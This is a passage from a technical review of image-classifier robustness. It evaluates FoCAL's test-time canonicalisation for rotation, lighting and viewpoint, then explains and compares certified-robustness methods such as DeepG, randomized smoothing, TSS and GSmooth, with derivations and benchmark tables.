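With FoCAL, accuracy is nearly the same for upright and rotated pictures, as the theory predicts, and the remaining gap of one to two points probably comes from cropped corners and interpolation. But the method sometimes rotates upright pictures by mistake, which lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on them by almost nine points. Given these results, the method improves ResNet-50's overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the pictures are randomly rotated. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%.

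To test changes in lighting, Singhal and colleagues altered the colour or contrast of whole pictures from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and classified them with CLIP. FoCAL raised accuracy by an average of 9.9 points for colour shifts and 4.1 points for contrast, with gains of nearly 15 and 12 points for the largest changes. These tests favour FoCAL because it searched the same family of changes that the researchers had used to alter the pictures, so its options usually included a version close to the original. Moving a real lamp also moves the shadows, which an overall change of colour or contrast cannot undo.

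FoCAL estimated the colour of the light with a median error of 6.4 degrees, measured as the angle between the estimated and true colours, compared with 1.3 degrees for a specialised supervised method by Barron and Tsai. A simple rule that assumes the average colour of a scene is grey had an error of about 10 degrees. FoCAL looks for typical colours, which aren't always neutral, as in a photograph of a sunset. Its large error therefore matters for colour correction but doesn't show that the classifier would fail.

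### How much of the viewpoint gain comes from FoCAL

Singhal and colleagues tested FoCAL on Objaverse-LVIS, a collection of 3D models. They rendered each object from 36 viewpoints and ranked the views by the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. On the lowest-ranked view of each object, FoCAL raised accuracy from 12% to 62%.

The 12% is low because the researchers chose the view on which this same classifier did worst, so almost any other view would have scored higher. Replacing that view with a single random view from the same generator raised accuracy to 56.2%, compared with 61.6% for the view that FoCAL chose. Choosing a view by its energy therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 50 points gained. FoCAL's choice helped more when accuracy was averaged over easy and hard starting views, where picking the worst view matters less. There, FoCAL reached 79.5% and a random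 view 67.8%. FoCAL also somewhat lowered accuracy on views that the classifier already handled well.

The choice of objects probably helped too. Singhal and colleagues kept 14,789 of 46,207 objects, leaving out those that the classifier recognised in fewer than 10% of the views and those without one clearly dominant prediction. They did this because many Objaverse labels overlap, such as "orange" and "mandarin orange". But it also removed objects that the classifier could hardly recognise from any side, for which a better view would not have helped.

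TRELLIS was also trained on Objaverse itself, so it may have reproduced the hidden side of a test object from that object, or a very similar one, in its training data. For a new object, it would have had to predict the hidden side without such an example.

CO3D consists of videos filmed around real objects, so testing on it avoids the problem of synthetic objects. Singhal and colleagues selected videos in which the classifier gave the correct label a probability above 80% in at least one frame and below a threshold in another, and tested FoCAL on a frame below the threshold. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove blurred or badly outlined frames, which left 1,504 of 11,157 at the stricter threshold of 30%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

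| Picture given to the classifier | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7 | 28.5 |
| Frame after a random in-plane rotation | 38.8 | 46.6 |
| TRELLIS view from one fixed direction | 45.9 | 53.4 |
| View chosen by FoCAL | 49.5 | 55.3 |

FoCAL improved accuracy by almost 44 points at the stricter threshold, but randomly rotating the flat picture gained 33 points without revealing any new surface. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the frames were selected. The classifier had failed on these exact pictures, and an arbitrary change was enough to correct many of the failures. Generating a new view from a fixed direction added another 7 points, and choosing the view by its energy added 3.6.

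FoCAL still had the highest score at both thresholds, but these controls suggest that its benefit for real objects is closer to 10 points than to 44, even on frames chosen for their difficulty. Measuring the benefit in ordinary use would require frames chosen regardless of the classifier's mistakes, so that the sample includes the many frames it already gets right.

### The cost, and when to pay it

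Singhal and colleagues give the cost of classifying one picture with FoCAL as

N × (C_transform + C_energy + C_inference)

where N is the number of candidates and the other terms are the costs of making a candidate, computing its energy and classifying it. This is an upper limit, since the program needs to classify only the winning candidate. With eight rotations and five diffusion steps for each, they estimate about 56 times the computation of a single classification, compared with 8 times for averaging over the same eight rotations.

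In unoptimised tests, processing one picture took 0.47 seconds for rotation with the CLIP energy alone, 5.2 seconds for colour and 13.3 seconds for viewpoint. At 13.3 seconds each, ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would take more than a week on one graphics card. The program can compute the energies of different candidates in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Building the 3D object takes 45% of the time for viewpoint and must finish before the program can render any views.

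Singhal and colleagues therefore suggest running FoCAL only on pictures that need it. In a preliminary test, they distinguished upright pictures from turned ones with 95% accuracy by comparing each picture's energy with its energy after a quarter turn in either direction. Such a check would avoid most of the computation and much of FoCAL's loss of accuracy on upright pictures.

The check's errors would still matter where rotated pictures are rare. If 5% of pictures are rotated and the check is wrong 5% of the time for both rotated and upright pictures, it flags 9.5% of pictures, and half of those are upright. The check also covers only in-plane rotation. For a new photograph that might have an odd angle, viewpoint or lighting, someone still has to decide which kind of candidates to generate, and Singhal and colleagues leave open how a program could make that choice.

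## Certified robustness to image transformations

When a search finds no rotation that fools a classifier, a harmful angle may still lie between the ones it tried. A certificate is a proof that no such angle exists in a stated range. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) rotated each test picture by 100 random angles of up to 30 degrees, and a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 69.2% of the pictures correctly at every angle tried. They proved that the label was correct at every angle in that range for 63.6% of the pictures. The worst-case accuracy on the test pictures therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.2%.

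A certificate has three limits:

- The set it covers. A proof for rotations of up to 30 degrees doesn't apply at 31 degrees, or at 20 degrees combined with a shift. It also assumes a particular way of filling in the pixels of the turned picture.
- The confidence level. If the proof relies on random samples, there is a small, stated chance that it is wrong.
- The model it applies to. Many certificates cover a network together with added noise and a vote over many copies, and they don't carry over to the same network run once.

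A certificate for a new photograph guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same under the certified transformations. Certified accuracy also requires that label to be correct, so researchers can measure it only on test pictures whose correct labels are known.

### Bounding every pixel

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a system called DeepG that needs no confidence level, because its proofs are deterministic. As a picture turns, the value of each pixel follows a curve, and DeepG encloses that curve between two straight lines. Their example follows one pixel of an MNIST digit over turns of 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians). DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

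1. It samples a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line that stays at or below these points is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle.
2. It checks the angles in between. At 45 degrees, the line gives 0.36 but the pixel's true value is 0.30, so the line is too high there. DeepG computes a limit on how fast the curve can change and uses it to show that the line is never more than 0.10 too high.
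3. It lowers the line by 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.9φ, lies below the curve at every angle in the range.

An older method used intervals, recording only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Lines are better because they capture how pixels change together. Suppose two pixels both have the value φ, for φ between 0 and 1, and a neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but intervals give a range from −1 to 1 because they include cases where one pixel is white and the other is black.

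A program called DeepPoly then carries the bounds through the network, layer by layer. Weighted sums keep the bounds linear, but setting negative values to zero puts a bend in the function, which DeepPoly encloses between two more lines. If the bounds show that the correct label's score stays above every other score over the whole range of angles, the proof is complete. Each enclosure loosens the bounds a little, so the proof can fail even when the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the range.

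Balunovic and colleagues tested small convolutional networks, with 9,618 neurons in three layers for MNIST and 45,216 in four layers for CIFAR-10. The percentages in the table are out of the pictures that the network classified correctly when unaltered. A picture is undecided if the attack found no error but DeepG could not prove that none exists.

| Test | Fooled by attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG | Undecided |
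|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| MNIST, resizing, rotation, brightness and contrast | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 |

For almost every CIFAR-10 image under rotation, either DeepG certified the classification or the attack found a rotation that changed it. When transformations were combined, far more images had neither result, even though the individual transformations were smaller.

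DeepG is also slow. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) reports that it took 35 seconds per MNIST digit for rotations and 263 seconds for shifts. Li and colleagues found that it was too slow and used too much memory to run on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network classified 71.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and DeepG certified 87.8% of those for rotations of up to 10 degrees, for a certified accuracy of 62.5%. When Li and colleagues widened the range to 30 degrees and allowed about 1,000 seconds per picture, DeepG certified only 10.6%. Some of that drop may come from the network, which had probably been trained only on rotations of up to 10 degrees.

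Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, gives the same kind of proof by a different method. It adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers, so that the input to be bounded is the angle instead of the pixels. An existing verifier for pixel-norm perturbations can then verify the extended network. Mohapatra and colleagues report that the average angle they could certify on MNIST was 46.24 degrees. From this average, Li and colleagues calculated that certified accuracy at 50 degrees is at most 92.48%. If more than 92.48% of the digits had a certified angle of at least 50 degrees, the average would exceed 0.9248 × 50 = 46.24. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 49.37% on CIFAR-10 at 30 degrees. The actual figures could be much lower.

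Certifying robustness to whole-pixel shifts doesn't require these methods, because there are only finitely many shifts to check. Shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction, the range that Engstrom and colleagues used on ImageNet, turn each image into 49 × 49 = 2,401 pictures. Running the classifier on all of them establishes whether it classifies the image correctly under every shift in that range.

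### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on randomly perturbed copies of an image. With the right kind of noise, this vote is guaranteed not to change under sufficiently small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues' vote over rotated copies had no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues derived the guarantee for noise added to pixels, and Fischer and colleagues extended it to noise added to the parameters of a transformation, such as the angle of rotation.

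Take a brightness shift, which adds the same number to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The smoothed classifier g draws a random shift β from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, applies it, and runs the original classifier f. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label:

g(x) = most likely label of f(x + β)

Let A be the winning label and B the runner-up, with shares p_A and p_B of the votes. Suppose an attacker brightens the picture by γ before g classifies it. The total shift in each copy is then γ + β, so g counts votes over the same family of pictures as before, but the bell curve is centred on γ instead of 0.

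How many votes can A lose? Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z (from here on, Φ no longer stands for the allowed set), and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. In the worst case for A, the copies that f labels A are those with the lowest values of β, below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the curve up by γ then leaves A with a share of

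Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ )

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement costs A more. By the same reasoning, B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + γ/σ). A still wins if its lowest possible share exceeds B's highest, which rearranges to

|γ| < σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128. Brightening or darkening the picture by less than 0.128 therefore can't change the label. At a shift of 0.1, A keeps at least 61% of the votes.

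This example assumes that pixel values aren't clipped. Ordinary image files can't store anything brighter than white, so a pixel of 0.95 that gains 0.1 becomes 1 instead of 1.05. Darkening it by 0.1 then gives 0.9, so the two shifts no longer cancel. Li and colleagues also leave out clipping, although they certify shifts of up to 0.4, and a shift of 0.4 would push every pixel above 0.6 past white. They suggest treating the clipping limits as extra parameters.

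The vote shares are estimates, so the program replaces p_A with a value that the true share exceeds with high confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, that value stays below 1. At 99.9% confidence, it is about 0.993 for 1,000 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000. With σ = 0.1, these values limit the radius to about 0.25 and 0.38, so a hundred times as much computation raises the limit by only about half.

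### Why two rotations don't make one

The derivation works because one brightness shift followed by another is a single larger shift. Rotation on a pixel grid lacks this property because it requires interpolation, and each interpolation blurs the image a little more. The same effect appears when a single row is shifted by half a pixel. Interpolation turns the row 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift of one pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0.

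Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once, because each rotation blurs the image slightly. If an attacker rotates the image by 15 degrees, the smoothed classifier g applies its random rotations to an image that is already blurred. It then votes over different images than before, so the proof fails.

Fischer and colleagues repair it by measuring the difference:

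ε = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x)

Here T rotates a picture by the given angle and interpolates. If the ℓ2 length of ε never exceeds some number E, a classifier whose output is unaffected by pixel changes of size up to E gives the two pictures the same label. The method builds such a classifier by ordinary smoothing with pixel noise, then smooths it again over angles, so each angle's vote is itself decided by a vote over noisy copies. With 50 random angles and 15,000 noisy copies at each, one CIFAR-10 picture takes 750,000 runs of the network.

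They offer three kinds of guarantee, which differ in how they treat E:

- The heuristic version ignores the interpolation error and smooths over angles alone. It proves nothing, but it is fast. On ImageNet pictures turned by up to 30 degrees, it raised accuracy from 56% to 76%, at about five seconds per picture. The harmful angles came from an attack on the original network, not on the vote, so 76% is probably too high for an attacker who targets the vote.
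- The distributional version bounds the error on sample pictures or on each test picture. The resulting certified accuracy should hold for new pictures from the same source, on average.
- The individual version certifies a single incoming picture, which somebody may already have turned, without access to the original.

For pixel noise, a single proof provides the last two. If the altered picture x′ is within a distance r of the original x, then x is also within r of x′, so a proof around x′ covers x. Rotation is harder because it blurs the picture, so turning it back doesn't restore the original. The individual version therefore computes a range of possible values for each pixel, which covers every original that could have produced x′. These ranges can be wide, which makes E large and the proof hard. The method certified 81% of MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees,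 taking about 25 seconds per digit.

### Filling the gaps between angles

Li and colleagues avoid smoothing over angles altogether. Their method, TSS, smooths only with pixel noise, which gives each turned picture a certified ℓ2 radius R. It then certifies a range of angles as follows:

1. Turn the original picture to N evenly spaced angles and find R at each one.
2. Compute a number M that is at least as large as the ℓ2 distance from any picture in the range to the nearest of these N pictures.
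3. If the correct label wins at all N angles and M is smaller than every R, the label is correct over the whole range.

To compute M, the program places n finer angles between each neighbouring pair and measures the distances there. It then adds an allowance for the gaps that remain, based on the fastest rate at which the distance can change. The finer angles need little computation because the program only has to turn the picture, not classify it. In one CIFAR-10 set-up, N was 556 and n was 200, so the network had to classify the picture at only 556 of roughly 110,000 angles.

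Rotating an image leaves empty corners, and a pixel that suddenly turns black would exceed the allowance for pixel changes. TSS therefore blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about 21% of a square image. The certificate applies to the network with this mask in place.

### Transformations without a formula

Some changes, such as zoom blur, are awkward to analyse one by one. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate network to imitate the transformation. It has the form

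τ(θ, x) = H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) )

where θ holds the perturbation parameters, and F₁, F₂ and H are networks. The parameters and the picture meet in a simple sum, which is what makes the analysis possible. GSmooth adds random noise to θ, with standard deviation σ₁, and to the sum inside the surrogate, with standard deviation σ₂. If F₁ is linear, with matrix A₁, the certified radius is

R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / 2M*

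M* = max √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² )

Here D measures how far the transformation is from composing neatly, and the maximum is taken over the allowed parameters. If D is zero, M* is 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the one for brightness. A larger D shrinks the radius, but more noise inside the surrogate partly offsets this.

The proof applies to the surrogate, so Hao and colleagues add a correction for its error. If the surrogate's output is always within ε of the real transformation's, the true radius is at least R(1 − Aε) for some constant A. Small errors on sampled pictures don't by themselves establish that bound of ε, because the error could be large on other pictures. Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets have a similar gap between the model and the real change.

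On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 44.6% of images as robust to zoom blur, 45.3% to pixelation and 25.0% to defocus blur, each up to a stated strength. Hao and colleagues list no earlier method that could certify robustness to any of these. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6%, five percentage points below TSS, probably because TSS uses a bound designed for rotation. The hardest dataset they tested was CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 categories.

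### Certified accuracy for rotation

The table compares certified accuracy (in per cent), the number of network runs and the time for each picture. The figures from Fischer and colleagues are for the distributional version with a separate error bound for each test picture.

| Method and test | Certified | Network runs per picture | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, CIFAR-10, 30° | 10.6 | None (no sampling) | About 1,000 |
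| Fischer and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 10° | 37 | 750,000 | 144 |
| Fischer and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 30° | 22 | 750,000 | 174 |
| Fischer and colleagues, ImageNet, 30° | 16 | 500,000 | 470 |
| TSS, CIFAR-10, 10° | 70.6 | Up to 10,000 per angle | 53 |
| TSS, CIFAR-10, 30° | 63.6 | Up to 10,000 per angle | 141 |
| TSS, ImageNet, 30° | 30.4 | Up to 10,000 per angle | 2,358 |

The times come from different machines, so only large differences are informative. TSS usually needs far fewer runs than its limit because it stops sampling an angle once R clearly exceeds M, and stops processing the picture at the first failure.

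The ImageNet figure of 16% is also a weaker claim than the others. Fischer and colleagues found that bounding the interpolation error over all angles would take too much computation for such large images, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. The certificate therefore holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random in the same way.

TSS probably does so much better on CIFAR-10 because it can reduce the error that its pixel noise has to cover. Using more angles makes the images at neighbouring angles more alike, so a small amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.05) is enough. Fischer and colleagues have to cover the blur from rotating an image twice, which stays the same however many angles they sample. They therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

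Fischer and colleagues revised their published results after Li's group pointed out a bug in the code, and Li and colleagues corrected one that a researcher found in their own first version. A faulty implementation can inflate certified accuracy even when the theorem is correct, and the error is hard to notice because attacks are unlikely to expose it.

### What the proof costs in accuracy

How much accuracy is lost depends on the kind of noise the proof requires. The table gives the percentage accuracy of TSS on 500 ImageNet pictures. The undefended network scored 74.4% on the same pictures, unaltered. Attacked accuracy is the accuracy under the stronger attacks Li and colleagues designed for these transformations.

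| Change | Undefended, attacked | TSS, natural | TSS, attacked | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.4 | 18.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% | 0.0 | 72.2 | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 46.2 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 37.0 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
| Resizing, up to 30% | 49.8 | 50.8 | 36.4 | 26.4 |

For brightness changes, the noise is a single number added to the whole image. With σ = 0.4, a shift of 0.4 can be certified if 84% of the noisy copies get the winning label. The network loses only about two percentage points of natural accuracy and is robust to nearly every shift in the range.

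Certifying robustness to rotation reduces accuracy far more, because TSS turns rotation back into a problem about pixel distances. On ImageNet, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel value, half the distance from black to white, and natural accuracy falls by 28 points. Halving the noise to 0.25 raises natural accuracy to 55.6% but lowers certified accuracy to 9.8%, because R is too often smaller than M. Doubling the noise to 1.0 lowers both natural and certified accuracy.

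Under attack by rotation alone, the certified network does no better than the undefended one, as their scores differ by only 0.8 points, or four pictures out of 500. Under attack by resizing, the certified network does 13 points worse. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 network scored 52.8% on their grid of rotations and shifts, though without a proof of robustness. Ordinary training on tilted pictures is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the fewest errors on tilted photographs.

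The certified network looks better when the changes are combined. It had 36.4% accuracy under attacks using rotation, a brightness shift of up to 0.2 and a little pixel noise together, compared with 14.0% for the undefended network. Li and colleagues could certify an accuracy of 26.6%.

Certification is also slow. At 2,358 seconds per image, certifying the 500 ImageNet pictures takes almost two weeks on one graphics card, and the full validation set would take more than three and a half years. That may be acceptable for testing a system before release, but it is too slow for certifying each photograph as a camera takes it.

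### How far this is from a change of viewpoint

These certificates already cover a few camera movements, at least roughly. Rolling the camera about its line of sight rotates the image in its plane. Moving towards or away from a flat sign that faces the camera resizes the sign in the image, and the 30% range above corresponds to distances from about 23% closer to 43% farther. Turning the camera on the spot brings new scenery into the frame but doesn't reveal the hidden side of any object, so a formula for flat pictures would work there too.

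Smoothing over camera positions around an object would require views that a single photograph doesn't contain. The approach in TSS is more promising, because its smoothing adds only pixel noise and so needs no knowledge of the scene when the classifier runs. Li and colleagues say that it extends to any change under which the pixel values vary continuously, apart from a limited number of jumps. With an accurate 3D model, one could render pictures from many positions, certify each one and bound the differences between neighbouring pictures.

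The bound would have to allow for the sudden pixel changes at outlines, and the number of images would grow quickly with the number of parameters. If one parameter needs 556 values, two need about 309,000 combinations, and the six parameters of a camera position need about 3 × 10¹⁶. A proof looks feasible for a small arc at a fixed distance, but not for all views of an object unless a much coarser spacing is enough.

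Such a proof would also apply only to the 3D model, not to the object itself. The tests in *ViewFool* showed that a view can fool a classifier in a reconstruction but not in the original model. The reverse can presumably happen too, which would make a certificate false for the real object.

A moving lamp is easier to handle in one respect, because the brightness of matt objects without shadows is a weighted sum of the lighting coefficients. The effects of two lighting changes therefore add exactly, and the simple derivation for brightness would apply. But the program would need the shape of the scene in every photograph, and the sum would not hold where there are shadows or clipping.
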